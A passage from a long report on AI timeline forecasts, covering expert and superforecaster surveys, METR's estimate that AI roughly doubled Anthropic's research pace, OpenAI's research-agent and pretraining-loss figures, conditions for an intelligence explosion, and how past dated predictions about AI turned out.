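The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. If the conditional chance rises steadily between those years, it reaches 62.5 per cent in about 2057, so the overall median is roughly seven years later than the date usually quoted.

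This calculation is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60, 80 and 95 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50, 20 and 90 per cent respectively. The two medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30, 16 and about 86 per cent, with a median of 30 per cent. FRI could get the correct figure by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

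The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is. It doesn't include disagreement between experts, which accounted for 51 per cent of the total variation in forecasts in LEAP's first three waves. If opinions about AGI vary as much, a sizeable minority of the panel expects it well before 2039.

Even so, definitions can't explain so large a gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project, whose members think top-expert-dominating AI may well exist before 2028. LEAP's AGI has to do well in every non-physical occupation, but it only has to beat the 90th percentile, while the AI Futures Project requires AI to match the best specialists. Requiring most of the panel to agree could add some delay, given how people argued over Astra, but hardly decades. The two groups differ mostly because they expect AI to improve at very different speeds.

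### Signs that the panel expected a slowdown

Other answers from Wave 8 suggest why the panel's dates were so late. FRI asked about METR's time horizon for software tasks at 80 per cent success, for which the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which would mean the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

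The two expert medians may come from different people, and some panellists may have doubted that METR could find enough long tasks to measure. Still, the most natural reading is that many experts thought the trend would continue for the rest of the year and then slow down. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of three hours and six minutes, so the forecast for the end of December was already close to coming true. Similarly, in an earlier wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a new model reached the coding score that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030 soon after the survey closed.

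The panel's opinions had changed little since the previous summer. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale on which a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, is level 7, electricity level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their other answers imply only a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Many evidently think that AI could transform society as much as agriculture did without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

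Wave 8 closed almost four months before OpenAI released Astra and six months before METR reported on Anthropic's progress, so the panel's date of 2050 is not evidence of how experts reacted to either. The next two waves were on other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, on possible benefits, ended on 7 July, also before Astra's release.

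One result from Wave 10 helps to explain why many panellists seem less excited about fast progress than company leaders are. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 was rapid, compared with about 2 per cent a year over the past two decades. Growth of 5 per cent would be remarkable for a rich country, but China grew faster for decades without AGI. The median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth reaching 10 per cent. Most panellists apparently think that obstacles in the wider economy would prevent anything like a singularity, even if machines surpassed the best human minds.

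### What superforecasters add and what they lack

Superforecasters might seem to avoid the selection problem, because they were chosen for their accuracy and didn't need to believe that AI was important. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site. They also took more care over the surveys, spending a median of 90 minutes on each.

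In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts in 69 per cent of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26 per cent and more in 4 per cent. The median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide 8 per cent of ride-hailing trips in the United States by 2030, while the median expert thought 20 per cent. By Wave 8, the superforecasters' average forecast of AI's impact had risen by 0.39 of a level, about twice the experts' rise. Their median date for AGI, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also put the chance of that happening at 80 per cent, so their overall median must be later than 2047.

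The agreement between the two groups reduces the concern about selection bias, since superforecasters did not choose careers in AI. It is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because both groups rely on much the same public information. Superforecasters have no access to unreleased models, and most have never trained a model, so they depend on experts to judge which problems are hard.

Superforecasters also built their record mainly on a different kind of question. Tournament questions, such as whether a government will fall within a year, resolve quickly, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Many also have useful precedents, so a forecaster can start from how often similar governments have fallen. AGI has no agreed precedent. Comparing it with electricity suggests decades of gradual change, while comparing it with recent software benchmarks suggests a few years, and skill at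 geopolitics does little to help a forecaster choose between them. That skill did not carry over well to recent AI progress, which Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated more than AI experts did.

As LEAP's short-range questions resolve, FRI will identify the most accurate forecasters in each group and look at their long-range forecasts, hoping to learn which panellists deserve the most trust. The plan is sensible, but it works only if people who are right about test scores in 2027 are also more likely to be right about AGI in 2050. Nobody has been able to check that, because no one yet has a record of forecasting AI accurately over 25 years.

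## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research, and the forecasts built on them

By 2026 AI was doing part of the work of improving itself. If AI is speeding up that work by a growing amount, forecasts that extrapolate from past trends will give dates that are too late. A few companies hold most of the evidence. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records, and OpenAI published its own measurements.

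### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

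METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Dividing 29 by 15 gives METR's headline figure, that progress became about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

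The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for possible errors in METR's method. When METR changed its assumptions, including how it estimated the difficulty of test questions, the result ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

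Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post with redrawn versions of METR's graph, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Mythos was the first in a family of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. If much of the gain came from the increase in size, Anthropic can't count on repeating it every year.

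Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. So a faster rise in test scores isn't enough to establish how much of the speedup came from AI doing research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

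METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up as it stood in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

One researcher told METR in an interview that coding an idea and getting the experiment running used to take a day or two, so some ideas weren't worth the trouble. With AI, he tries more of them. Other researchers had AI monitor experiments or make measurements that would once have taken too much effort, and some gave agents ten ideas at a time.

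Anthropic removed most of the rest from the published version, including, METR wrote, a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers can see the trend in the index, but not METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or the figures for some key research inputs. They can therefore argue about the 1.9, as dprkay did, but have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

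Mowshowitz suspects that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

At least in August, Anthropic's public wording made the speed-up from AI sound smaller than its private figures did. In a public document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds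 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

The most serious challenge to the 80 per cent is about a different kind of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the finished model. If AI let them produce ideas faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

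software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs double relative to their old path, progress also doubles. Doubling labour alone would have raised progress by only about 46 per cent (a factor of 2^0.55), less than half of that gain. After allowing for a scale-up of this kind, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 per cent.

He infers the scale-up from Anthropic's incentives because the relevant figures are not public. One could also argue that AI still caused the whole gain if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful. But forecasts still need to separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra chips, because a company can run more copies of its AI researchers fairly easily but can't keep doubling its experimental hardware at short notice.

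### From 1.9 to 1.7, and from 1.7 to ten times

The AI Futures Project turned METR's two numbers into an estimate of what AI alone had contributed. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 more than the old rate, and 80 per cent of that excess is 0.72. So with AI's help but none of the other new factors, the pace would be

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times the historical rate. With AI's share at 50 per cent instead, the answer is 1.45. If METR's lower figure of 1.4, for all developers, is the better measure of the total, an 80 per cent share gives 1.32. Much of the argument about 2027 therefore starts from a number that could reasonably be anywhere from about 1.3 to well over 2.

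Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires far more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains this by treating capability as the product of training compute and software. If each normally accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software normally accounts for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

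Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, and Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than nine extra colleagues.

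Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but the match is limited evidence, since her estimate could be off by a factor of two and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools, even though they thought the tools were making them faster.

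Those tools are long out of date, but other reasons to distrust self-reports still apply. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey from earlier that year and thought it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. People may also report how much faster they work when the company cares about how much more value they produce. METR (2026) explained in its own survey that someone who uses AI to make a chart they would never otherwise have made finishes the task very quickly but gains little.

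Counts of code are more objective. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. His result is a lower bound for an earlier period, so it is compatible with a figure of ten but doesn't give it much support.

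### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Lifland and colleagues combined several simple extrapolations with the AI Futures Model, their full simulation of AI progress. Each method gives a date for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace continues without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
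| Staff reports of labour uplift | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research tasks that AI handles keeps rising on trend | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift per index point | Each point on the index brings more uplift than the last, at a steadily rising rate | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough for a runaway | Some time in 2027 |
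| Full model | AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August edition of the forecast, shows how a labour-uplift extrapolation works. The extrapolation concerned a less demanding milestone, an "automated coder" that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, and that it would need to make them about 20 times as fast to reach the milestone. The method tracks the uplift minus one, so this quantity had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. He thought each doubling would take five months, so the milestone would be reached after 21 months, in May 2028.

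The forecast depends mostly on the doubling time. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above the long-run trend. With that figure, the automated coder would arrive around November 2027, six months sooner. They admitted that staff probably exaggerate, but argued that this matters little if the exaggeration is constant, because the growth rate stays the same. That is true, but staff may well become more enthusiastic about a tool as their colleagues start using it, which could increase the exaggeration.

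The other simple methods also have weak points. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but the ratings behind the estimate came from Anthropic's own models. Davidson's model produces a quick runaway only if a software-only runaway is possible, which is the point in dispute. Most of the methods also rely on the same year or so of data from one company, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

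For its February 2027 date, the group ran the full model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs AI usually had good research taste already, matching a median researcher by September 2026 in the median case. The full model also lets each improvement in AI speed up later ones, which the research-taste extrapolation leaves out. The dates moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this selected runs in which AI's contribution grew more slowly than in most of the original set.

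Keeping the few runs that match means assuming that the model was sound and that one of its unlikely cases came true. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. The apparent speed-up could instead mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues evidently don't take the model's soundness for granted, since they looked for faults in it, but they reached no firm conclusions.

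The measurement may also be wrong. Someone who started with a 4 per cent probability that the speed-up was real would think it as likely as a smaller one only if METR's finding were 24 times as probable under the real speed-up. The finding ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so it is hardly evidence that strong. The 4 per cent came from a model that had been a poor guide, and it is reasonable to give it less weight than an eleven-week investigation, but the same model's date of February 2027 then deserves less weight too.

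The group's final forecasts therefore rely on judgement as well as calculation. The forecasters all think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, which matches the results of most of the simple methods. Their 35 to 65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is less well supported, because the extrapolations stop at the SAR and only the full model covers what comes after.

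A more general reason for caution, according to Mowshowitz, is that when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating how fast it is accelerating makes a large difference to the forecast date.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI announced in a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is later than the AI Futures Project's date for a SAR, though OpenAI's goal may be easier to meet because it describes a researcher that works under human supervision.

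In November, OpenAI published a sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) shows in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for users.

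Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, but an intern who can do some jobs that take several days and fails at more than half of those that take an afternoon still needs a supervisor. The percentages are also hard to compare over time, because researchers choose what to delegate. The true improvement is larger than the figures suggest if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, and smaller if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

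OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000. The company would be unlikely to use that much computing power for research if it thought the agents were useless, but it may also give its researchers generous access because it sells the product.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published a more basic measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the abilities of modern AI come mainly from one simple process, training a model to predict text. A model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

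overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the right continuation a probability of e^−0.99, or 37 per cent. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40 per cent. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches a half, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

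The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare public evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still yields gains.

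One objection to Anthropic's index doesn't apply to this evidence. Companies can raise benchmark scores by training a model on similar questions or letting it reason for longer, but Pachocki measured models on plain prediction, which extra reasoning does not improve. The evidence has other weaknesses. With only thirteen models, each line has few points. Predicting OpenAI's code is a narrow test, and newer models may do better because they trained on more code like it. Above all, the curve doesn't show why loss fell faster. AI may have helped to find better methods, OpenAI may have used far more chips, or its researchers may have had a good idea of their own.

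### When acceleration sustains itself

None of these measurements directly tests Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each gain in AI's research ability to produce a larger one, even though good ideas become harder to find and the chips for testing them are limited.

Greenblatt's formula makes it possible to state the condition more exactly. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that the amount of research labour grows in proportion to A. Let C be the computing power available for experiments, and let d measure how quickly research gets harder as A rises. The growth rate of A is then

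g = k × A^0.55 × C^0.45 ÷ A^d

If C is fixed, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.55 − d), so progress accelerates only if d is below 0.55. If d is 0.4, each doubling of A takes about 10 per cent less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until some other limit stops it. If d is 0.7, each doubling takes 11 per cent longer, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work and keeps getting better at it. If the company could double its chips every time A doubled, progress would accelerate as long as d was below 1, but chips take time and money to make.

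Nobody outside the companies knows d with any confidence, and the published evidence doesn't reveal it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is worrying, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR could look for them or how close the nearest limit is.

Cotra infers from the steadiness of recent progress that AI must have been helping research more and more. Ideas get harder to find, so a fixed amount of help from AI would speed up progress only temporarily. Yet progress at Anthropic has stayed at twice the old pace for a year, while its human workforce has grown at much the same rate as before. If she is right, part of the feedback loop is already working. She points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within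 a year. But a steady pace despite increasing help from AI is what one would see if the gains and the rising difficulty were roughly in balance, and an explosion requires the gains to be larger.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, a post on a software developer's blog, doubts that research can keep accelerating for long. AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but the experiment still needs time on a cluster, electricity and clean data. As coding gets faster, waiting for results takes up a larger share of the total time. Greenblatt's formula only partly accounts for this, because it assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If some experiments have to run at full scale, no number of AI researchers can replace them. But better researchers waste fewer experiments, and someone with excellent judgement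 about which experiments to run might learn from one run what others learn from ten.

Present measurements also cover taste less well than any other ability. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index have a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. Deciding which of ten promising research directions should get next month's chips has neither, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. In March, according to METR's *Notes*, about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in a popular benchmark was not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Newer models are much better, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

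People and organisations can slow research down as well. OpenAI wrote in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Its staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If such decisions take up a fifth of a project's time and AI doesn't shorten them, the project could go at most five times as fast, even if everything else became instantaneous. A company in a race has a strong reason to hand those decisions to AI too, so this limit might not last. But the company would have to trust its models' judgement, and that depends on their research taste, which nobody can yet measure well.

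### Whether a singularity began in 2026

Mowshowitz suggests saying that recursive self-improvement has begun in earnest when people are less and less involved and the pace is rising in a way that should continue through what would once have been many years of progress. By that standard, it had not begun at either company by November. People were still choosing the research directions, and the agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. The forecasters most alarmed by METR's findings expect a SAR in 2027, and none of the methods in their update gives a date in 2026.

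The published index suggests the same thing. METR describes a single increase in pace, from 15 points a year to 29, whereas in an intelligence explosion the pace would keep increasing. The next year of scores should help distinguish the two, though perhaps not quickly. Anthropic will gain 29 points by October 2027 if it stays at 29 points a year, and about 42 if its pace doubles smoothly to 58 points a year over the same period. METR's confidence interval for the current pace already runs from about 22 to 42 points a year, so for at least several months, a company at the start of an intelligence explosion could look much like one that had sped up once.

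## How earlier dated predictions turned out

Earlier forecasts about AI have a poor record, which makes forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 harder to believe. Predictions of human-level AI have often named a year that was too early, though predictions of when AI would pass a particular test have often been too late.

As long as AGI hasn't arrived, the only predictions of its date that can be shown wrong are those whose date has passed, and all of those were too early. A list of failed predictions would therefore make forecasters look too optimistic even if most of them had predicted dates that were far too late.

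### Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

The best-known study of earlier dated predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

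The study is known for finding that AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. A date that far ahead makes the predictor's work seem relevant but probably won't embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the figures only weak evidence that predictors habitually choose such dates, since most of the predictions fell outside the range. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

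By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed. Their spread over time was similar to that of the other predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that recent predictors might be repeating old mistakes.

The study also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column apparently used to identify experts recorded how each prediction had been justified. Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a prediction. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the faulty conclusion in 2026.

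The groups' predictions differ once the groups are sorted properly. Armstrong found that 54 per cent of AGI researchers' predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The other AI researchers were also more likely to name a date over 75 years away. The AGI researchers may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected success.

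Public predictions also differ from private opinions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that public statements are biased early by less than a decade, partly because people who expect AI soon have more reason to speak up. The group's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, includes six predictions from before 1980 that probably put AI fewer years away than later ones did. But when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the early 1970s, the median answer was fifty years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. That guess, the early 2020s, now looks respectable, though partly by luck, since the survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years.

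Predicting that AGI was 15 to 25 years away may turn out to have been right once. A prediction made that way in 2010 would have fallen between 2025 and 2035, a range that many careful forecasters now think plausible.

### What company leaders predicted

Most of the predictions in the 2012 study came from researchers and writers. Since then, heads of AI companies have made some predictions with much shorter deadlines.

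| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Demis Hassabis: a solution to a famous mathematical problem | January 2025 | About July 2026 | Two months late, by another company |
| Dario Amodei: AI writing 90 per cent of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Late; true of Anthropic by September 2026 |
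| Sam Altman: first AI agents "join the workforce" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Largely true of programming, less so elsewhere |
| Dario Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk's prediction failed most clearly. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024). In the same interview he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). When 2025 ended, even Sequoia Capital, which thought AGI had arrived, estimated that agents could work reliably for only about half an hour.

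At Davos in January 2026, Musk said AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than 2027, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). He had set his first deadline about 20 months ahead, and the new ones were 11 and 23 months ahead. He also expected AI to surpass all of humanity combined in about five years, as he had in 2024. Morris notes that Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, flights to Mars and the Cybertruck were also too early, so his optimism isn't specific to AI. Before 2024 he had predicted full AGI for 2029, which is still possible and looks more plausible than the date that replaced it.

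Hassabis came much closer in January 2025, when he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within "a year or year and a half", according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, announced a solution in September 2026, about two months after the latest date he had given. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one, Scientific American reported. OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

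Amodei made a more specific prediction about code in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. "The code" most naturally means code everywhere, and AI was not writing 90 per cent of that by September 2025. Amodei later argued that the claim was already true inside Anthropic. The company reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude accounted for over 90 per cent of its code contributions that September, a year after the deadline. The prediction that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026 failed.

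A 90 per cent share also does not show that AI has replaced programmers. If a company's programmers write as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI's share is 90 per cent. A company that sells a coding model can raise the figure by telling its staff to use the model. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar effect with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It started as a description and became a target that chipmakers worked to meet.

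Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". He could hardly be wrong, having written "may", but in programming he was more or less right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that by September Claude Code was earning Anthropic over $500 million a year. General-purpose agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, attracted relatively few users. Programming agents clearly changed what some software companies produced, but there is little sign that agents had a comparable effect on other industries in 2025.

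It is too early to judge Amodei's larger prediction. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could, for example, prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so its absence at the end of 2026 wouldn't prove him wrong. In January 2025 he said more firmly that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by the end of 2027. AI has proved unsolved theorems, though a mathematician guided it in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. It still fails more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give it, which is hard to reconcile with being better than almost everyone at almost everything.

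80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that company leaders have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress, and that they may be wrong by only a few years. These five predictions fit that conclusion, though people tend to remember a leader's boldest claims, which are the most likely to fail.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it describes the path to superintelligence in detail, with numbers, rather than just giving a date. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated how fast each measure had progressed relative to the scenario. Overall, progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

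The scenario's accuracy varied by measure. It predicted that AI would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizons matched a typical run of the forecasters' model, but was only 66 per cent as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. A reader who saw that curve in April 2025 would reasonably judge the forecast by it.

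The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI automating its own research over the course of 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so the process would start in late 2027. By the same calculation it would end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

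In July they added a note that the pace looked more like 75 per cent. In August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75 per cent, AI would be able to replace a company's human software engineers in mid-2027. Some of the apparent improvement may come from changes in the grading, because the August version left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed one for SWE-bench. The August review also found some clear misses in the story. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, although the scenario said it would, and the public was much less concerned about AI than predicted.

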